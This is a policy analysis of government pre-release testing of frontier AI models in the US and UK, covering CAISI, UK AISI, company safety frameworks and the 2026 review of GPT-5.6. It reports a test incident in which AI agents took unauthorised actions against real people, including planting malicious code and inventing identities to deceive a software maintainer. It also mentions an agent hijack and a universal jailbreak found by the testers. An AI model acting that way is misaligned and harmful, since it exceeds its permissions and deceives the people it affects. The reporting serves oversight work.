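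The United States continued to test American models. In September 2025, NIST (2025) credited CAISI and UK AISI with security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. By 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's emphasis on innovation without guardrails. But the institute had been doing this work under both presidents, so the testing had changed much less than the rhetoric.

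NIST gave no durations for the 40 evaluations, so it is impossible to tell whether the change of policy made them longer or shorter.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI's position weakened soon after the May announcement. White House officials had the announcement taken down. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. Some officials thought Cairncross was using this to gain more say over testing. Others complained that the order created a new group to do what CAISI already did.

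CAISI continued to test models internally, but outsiders could no longer check the results or learn from the methods. The halt had at least one apparent exception. In July, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

At the end of June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser to ask that CAISI resume publishing where possible. He praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models and said that more published research would help American developers compete (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

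CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

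CAISI also has far less money than UK AISI. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer also counts a government loan to CAISI worth $5 million a year, which leaves UK AISI with about six times as much funding. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

By November CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) calls the change confusing, since researchers use the new term for AI far beyond today's. A change in whom CAISI reports to probably matters more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently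 asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften CAISI's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more influence and money.

### American testers first

UK AISI has had more money and more freedom to publish, but it depends on American companies for the models it tests. In September 2026 its access to those models became uncertain.

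Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

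On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the purpose was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June order already envisaged a preview for the US government alone, before any trusted partner got access.

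The request may not fully explain why UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1. UK AISI tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, even though that model was also limited to selected American organisations after a US review.

In late July, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It left the agents' internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which was normal practice. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

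UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. The institute has since begun to restrict internet access and monitor runs live. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations in August, weeks before it withheld Mythos 5.1. That pause could explain the missing test just as well as American pressure could, and both may have contributed.

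Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month on which Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI. But the institute's loss of access was partial and temporary. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). OpenAI had also submitted that model for the American review. In November, UK AISI was again among the outside testers before a launch, testing the model behind Mythos 5.2.

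Testing in sequence does little harm to British testing if the developer waits for both governments to finish. If it launches as soon as the Americans have finished, UK AISI may have only days to test the model, or no time at all. The former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so an American-first rule can leave the better-equipped team with less time.

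### Many fixes and no known delays

Government testing has led developers to fix security weaknesses. CAISI showed in 2025 that an attacker could hijack ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Anthropic changed its defences after the two institutes found ways around them.

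When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts found a more serious problem, a universal jailbreak. This single method got the model to answevery malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test, and it also worked when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. OpenAI's late, unverified repair was meant to fix this weakness. If the institute had been able to insist on a retest, the release might have come later, though probably not by much.

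Neither institute's findings are publicly known to have delayed a release. For the United States, the evidence goes beyond the lack of any reported delay. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), although CAISI and its predecessor had been testing models for well over a year. The request came from two White House offices, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved.

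CAISI also had little influence when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month. It seems to have tested the technology days before the shutdown, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. Anthropic then promised to work more closely with the government on pre-release testing, so the withdrawal may have increased CAISI's access more than any of CAISI's findings had.

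Testing rarely causes delay, partly because much of it runs alongside development. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. Testers can then find problems months before a release date, when they are easier to fix. A developer might also have postponed a launch by a few days because of a test and never mentioned it, so the absence of known delays is weaker evidence against short delays than against long ones, which are more visible.

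Published fixes don't show everything each institute contributes. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That could mean the British testers are better, which their larger budget would help explain. But CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and developers may be unable to describe the results.

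### Testing without a veto

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it costs little. CAISI's annual budget is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and the developer gets help from specialists who may know more than its own staff about weapons or state-backed hackers. In the testing formula, this help raises k, the rate at which testing removes expected loss, and adds almost nothing to the cost of delay, so even a purely self-interested developer should want it.

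Voluntary testing also depends on trust, and the access companies have given the institutes suggests a good deal of it. Companies have shared details of their internal security and models without safeguards. In June 2026, OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, just as the White House was restricting it. A company might be less open with a body that could block its product, because any weakness it revealed could become a reason to do so. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever was in charge.

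Critics of voluntary testing object first that the institutes never get some models. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Transformer makes a similar point about the models that CAISI does test, since neither the developers nor other officials have any legal duty to listen to it. A tester that can't block a release, as the FDA can block a drug, also gives developers no reason to do extra testing of their own.

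These objections are strongest when a flaw would take a long time to fix. A developer will readily make a fix that takes a day, and the documented fixes are mostly of this kind. It has much less reason to delay a finished model for two months because a government tester is worried. There is no public case of either institute persuading a company to accept such a delay.

An institute that cannot block a release can still make it embarrassing by publishing its findings, or persuade officials with legal powers to act. In June 2026 CAISI lost most of its ability to apply pressure through publication, and it has had little success persuading officials. UK AISI is better placed because it publishes often, works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings to regulators. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But pressing an American company harder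 increases the risk that UK AISI will lose access to that company's next model.

Legislators have considered strengthening the institutes. In the United States, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors, but developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations. Either measure would make it harder for a president to sideline CAISI, but CAISI would still have no power to stop a release.

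Britain has come closer to making testing compulsory, though only in announced plans. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would legislate the following year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. It repeatedly postponed the bill, and two years later there was still no such law. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British AI bill.

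That order makes some sense for a country whose institute mostly tests foreign models. A British law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching there late or not at all. An agreement that included the United States would be harder to avoid. Until one exists, UK AISI's access depends on the goodwill of the companies and, since September, of the US government.

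## What changed when US policy turned to competitiveness in 2025

Before 2025, the United States had voluntary testing agreements and one compulsory rule, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order behind that rule on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next year or so, some developers tested new models for less time, published safety reports late or loosened their own safety rules. Several of these changes had begun under President Biden, so the timing alone doesn't show that the change in policy caused them.

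### The duty to report

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At full speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

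Companies had to describe their training runs, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and explain how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to hand over any results it already had on biological weapons, hacking, influence operations and self-replication. The reporting rule set no minimum amount of testing, so a company that tested for a week instead of six months would still have complied. The rule also gave officials no power to hold back a model.

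Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president gather information about industries that national defence depends on. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted this Cold War law with the broad social harms, such as discrimination and lost jobs, that had motivated the order. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defended the link to defence in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment were coming to rely on AI, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and how well they would resist an attack.

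The bureau sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said they would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model", but a report carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review noted that she did not say what the government might do with the data. On 29 January, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting duty among the administration's completed actions.

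In September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports on companies' plans for the next six months. Companies would have 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau estimated that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time jobs, so the paperwork could hardly have delayed a release.

The duty also covered very few models. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and acknowledged that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of that threshold. Some 2025 models, such as xAI's Grok 4, probably exceeded it, so the duty ended just as it would have begun to matter. Because companies' answers were confidential, outsiders can't tell how many test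 results the government received or whether it acted on any. The bureau took comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024 and does not appear to have finished it before Trump took office.

### The repeal and the Action Plan

Trump revoked the 2023 order through a wider order cancelling many of Biden's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. It called for officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, and for agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that aim. The order did not mention safety tests. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

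The repeal left in place the voluntary commitments that sixteen companies had made to the Biden White House, including a promise to have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models. The government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued, under an institute that was soon renamed.

In July 2025 the administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which it called a "roadmap to win the race", but the plan gave government testing a larger role than the January order had suggested. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed its warning that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. Under the plan, CAISI would evaluate models for these risks with the security agencies. The law firm Steptoe described the safety measures as mostly guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, with no binding rules.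 According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan also proposed a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and a "hackathon" to find their weaknesses.

None of this required developers to do anything. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress, with no public evidence on the other 33. Agencies had done more in some areas, including model evaluation, but the evaluations listed in the report were all of Chinese models and had no obvious bearing on how long American developers tested their own.

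The federal government has not replaced the reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the June 2026 order on pre-release access did not mention a national reporting and disclosure standard, although six months earlier the administration had planned to explore one. US states and the European Union now impose the main legal duties on developers to disclose their safety practices.

### From months to days at OpenAI

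In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

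OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, OpenAI published a new version of the safety framework it had introduced in December 2023. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still run slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

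This is a partial answer. An update to a familiar model may need less study than GPT-4 did in 2022. But faster testing helps only if someone has time to act on a bad result, and OpenAI gave no figures for how long its testing took. The testers' accounts are also hard to generalise from, because the testers were anonymous and GPT-4 is an unusual baseline, having been such a large advance on earlier models.

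The size of the reported cut suggests that the two periods were not really comparable. In the testing formula, with the hypothetical developer's k of 0.25, testing time falls from 26 weeks to one only if the ratio of expected loss to weekly cost of delay shrinks about 500-fold. Neither a friendlier government nor a new rival would plausibly cause that alone. Differences in the models and in the speed of the tests probably account for much of the cut.

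US policy favoured speed as much in August 2025 as it had in April, but testing periods did not simply keep shrinking. METR had access to GPT-5 for up to four weeks before its release that August.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. The company said it had tested the model but considered the release experimental, and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But within days it let people use the model for free in its chatbot. Google published a short card about three weeks after launch, and critics complained that it included little about the model's dangerous abilities.

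xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with no system card at all. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after launch, covering subjects such as biology, hacking and deception. Unlike Google, xAI had never joined the 2023 White House commitments.

A late report meant that outsiders couldn't check the tests during the weeks when a new model was spreading fastest, though it does not prove that the tests were late or missing. Google and xAI later became more punctual. Google published a model card and a report under its own safety framework when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and xAI released Grok 4.1 with a model card that month.

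### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI changed its release rules in the framework it published in April 2025. Under the 2023 version, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new version dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no practical role, and kept two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may release one only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm and needs such safeguards during development as well.

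OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. Fortune (2025) described this change as making compulsory tests for political disinformation voluntary. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

The most contested change was a clause about competitors in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

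These conditions are stricter than some headlines implied, but they still tie OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If a dangerous model is already on the market, a second one may add little risk, so the main condition becomes easier to meet in the situation the clause is for. Two developers with the same clause could each keep lowering their safeguards while remaining slightly safer than a third. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, was among the critics.

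In 2026 OpenAI tightened its practice under this framework. In August it paused work on Astra, then unreleased, because early tests suggested that the model might reach the Critical level for hacking. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards.

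OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is changing again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it because models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, though OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

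Who applies it is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic gives up a promise

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models until adequate protection was in place.

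On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding public goals, and promises to grade itself on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps this structure.

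One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the rewrite was that tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so the company could not easily argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also been inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such trials ended.

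Anthropic also thought it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The last reason it gave was "an anti-regulatory political climate". In 2023 it had hoped that governments would respond to the same danger signs by requiring safeguards from everyone, but by 2026 the US government was giving priority to competitiveness and growth.

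GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. It describes the new reports as valuable, though they rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself, and raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

### Scores before and after the repeal

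*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for comparing company practices before and after the repeal. It graded the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, using only what they had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before the repeal. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

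The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored 13%.

Companies fell short in areas that matter for dangerous models. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, and the average score was 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for all the risks named in the commitments, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

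A low score could mean that a company had not disclosed something it was doing, since most of the commitments did not require publication. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better. Even so, the results show that compliance was uneven while the White House still favoured safety.

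No one seems to have repeated this exact exercise since the repeal, but two other indexes have scored developers both before and after it. Scores fell in one and rose in the other. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team that includes some of the same researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Tegmark's institute publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. Between December 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI rose from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, and Anthropic from C to C+.

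The transparency index and the safety index both changed their questions and added companies over the period, so neither allows a clean comparison over time. The transparency index covers training data and computing power, which developers guard from competitors, while the safety index gives more weight to risk assessment and safety frameworks. A company could reveal less about how it built a model and more about how it tested it. Anthropic, for instance, published a detailed report on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI added safeguards reports to its framework in April.

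### Did the change of policy cause it?

Anthropic named the political climate as a reason for changing its own policy, which is the best direct evidence that the shift in US policy influenced the company. The link is also plausible, because a developer that expects binding rules has a reason to build up its safeguards early, while one that expects none may see a burdensome promise as a disadvantage that its rivals don't share. But politics was only one of Anthropic's three reasons, and a company that drops a promise has an incentive to blame circumstances. Anthropic also kept its promise for 13 months after the repeal and activated stricter safeguards during that time.

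The 2025 policy change may not fully explain the shorter tests, because OpenAI was reported to have rushed testing before then. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before announcing the model that May, when Biden was still president and the reporting duty was in force. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, also resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central cited his complaint when the 2025 report came out.

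The clause about rivals also had a precursor from before Trump won the election. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic noted that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Competition grew as the policy changed. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that was free to download and came close to the best American ones. Because both events happened on the same day, comparing dates cannot separate their effects. In their accounts of the Financial Times story, TechBriefly blamed competition from DeepSeek, and City AM blamed competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

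Keeping the 2023 order probably would not have prevented the changes either, since it did not require a minimum amount of testing or public reports. At most, it might have given officials an early warning about Grok 4 and led them to raise concerns in private.

The differences between companies are more informative than the dates. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all faced the same federal policy in the summer of 2025. Anthropic had just strengthened its safeguards, and OpenAI was giving METR several weeks to test GPT-5, while xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. That policy can't explain why the companies behaved so differently, although it may have made it easier for the least careful one to do less.

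The repeal itself therefore probably had little effect on how long developers tested their models or when they released them. The wider turn to competitiveness may have had more influence on developers' promises about the future, which are harder to keep if rivals never have to match them. But policy was not decisive even there, as Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, two months after loosening its rules and two months before Trump signed the order on pre-release access.

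## The US pre-release review of 2026 and the staged launch of GPT-5.6

Pre-release testing returned to the centre of US policy because of Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*, Anthropic considered the model too powerful for unrestricted access because it could find unknown flaws in IT systems that criminals might then exploit. The selected organisations would have time to strengthen their defences before the technology spread.

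The federal government had spent the previous 15 months removing requirements, but officials reacted quickly. SiliconANGLE (2026) discussed CAISI's new testing agreements of 5 May in the context of the concern that followed Mythos Preview's partial release. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on pre-release access.

The order's scheme closely resembles what Anthropic had already done, in that trusted partners get a powerful model first and use it to secure important systems. The main addition is that the government gets the model before the partners do. The resemblance makes the order's effect hard to judge, because a developer whose model is very good at hacking might well choose a staged release without the order.

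### From 90 days to 30

Axios reported that the order was delayed for weeks by infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the scheme should be. An early draft gave the government 90 days with a model before release, and the industry asked for 14. Trump cancelled a 21 May signing of the 90-day draft, and the version he signed twelve days later set a maximum of 30 days.

The length of the review window matters because developers now release models so often. Segreto counted 23 flagship releases by seven developers in the first half of 2026, or about one every 55 days for each developer. With a 90-day window, a developer would often have its next model ready before the government had finished reviewing the last one. A 30-day window takes up a little over half of the 55-day interval, and a 14-day window about a quarter. The burden would be smaller if some flagship models fell below the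 order's threshold, or if the review ran alongside the developer's own tests.

### How the scheme works

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, gave three agencies 60 days to set up the scheme: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

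The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can hack and to choose a threshold score. A model that scores above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protecting the developer's secrets during this period, including from leaks by insiders. The developer and the government then choose together which partners get early access.

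The order does not specify how long partners have a model before its public release. For GPT-5.6, that period was 13 days. If that became normal, a model given a full-length government review would reach the public 43 days after officials first received it.

Besides testing, officials can use those days to help defenders find and fix software flaws. Section 2 of the order created a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute fixes. It also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Judging by Commey's model of early access for defenders, a month is short for this work.

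Under its last clause, section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. A White House official later cited the order as a bar on mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the clause only stops officials from using section 3 as their authority for a licence. They keep whatever powers other laws give them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic's newest models and forced the company to withdraw them. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision, or a firm that officials kept off the partner list, could not sue under it.

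### What the order leaves out

The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its users, would fall outside the scheme if its hacking ability was below the threshold. GPT-5.6 shows why this could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the model High, the company's second-highest danger level, for biological and chemical risk as well as for hacking. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model before release, concluded that it could substantially help some people with biological work, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The government could still study such risks through CAISI's separate agreements, but the order gives it no review window for them.

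The order also doesn't specify what should happen after a bad result. It sets no standard for a model's safeguards, and a developer that learns of a serious weakness on day 29 doesn't have to delay release until it is fixed. The order sets no minimum period either, so a developer could give the government a single day with its model and still be within the limit of "up to 30 days".

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

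The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, but OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready in June. The government therefore dealt with the model before setting a benchmark, a threshold or a procedure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 3 June | Four private testing organisations begin work on GPT-5.6's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order leads Anthropic to withdraw its newest models |
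| 24 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discusses GPT-5.6 with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
| 25 June | News of the White House request to limit the launch becomes public |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts a preview for about 20 companies |
| 1 July | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returns to the market |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces a date for general release and widens the preview |
| 9 July | General release |

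OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before Anthropic's withdrawal and had let them preview the model's abilities. According to Axios, Lutnick still wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026) repeats a stronger account in which Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. In the best-documented account, which is milder, two White House offices asked OpenAI to start with a small group, and OpenAI agreed.

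Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began with around 20 companies. On 7 July OpenAI said it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to 9to5Mac. It opened the model to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told employees to expect.

The government's share of those 13 days is less clear. OpenAI said it did not prefer a staggered launch, which suggests it would otherwise have released the model to the public sooner. But it also planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government's request delayed the public launch very little if OpenAI wanted those two weeks anyway, but by the full 13 days if OpenAI planned them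 only because it had to wait. The delay could even have been longer, since earlier talks with officials may have pushed back the preview itself.

OpenAI's own explanation supports both readings. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributed the limited preview to the government's request. (Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The others are Terra and Luna.) OpenAI also gave two reasons of its own for a "phased release". The model's abilities had jumped, and there was uncertainty about how people might use it because benchmarks could not capture every use.

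A few private users had GPT-5.6 long before the government became involved in June, and had already formed an opinion of it by then. Pietro Schirano, who runs the software company MagicPath AI, wrote that he had been testing it "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), though he may have had an earlier version.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* points out that each extra week of waiting gave rivals time to win the business customers OpenAI wanted. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5, was also off the market for the first five days of the preview. After it returned on 1 July, Anthropic could sell it for eight days while OpenAI was still waiting to sell Sol to everyone. In the testing formula, waiting costs a company less when the rule also delays its rivals. Case-by-case decisions rarely delay two companies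 for the same days, so they lose this advantage.

### Request or approval?

Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo quoted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI's public post more cautiously described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan reported that OpenAI supplied names and the government gave feedback, but also that customers had to get clearance first. When the restrictions ended, a White House official rejected talk of a green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

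The official was probably right that the order created no such power, but in practice OpenAI had less freedom than this implies. Two weeks earlier, the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, and a company in OpenAI's position would think hard before refusing a request about its own models. Fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI had begun cooperating before that happened. OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

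TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company accepted it for now as the best path to a wider release within weeks.

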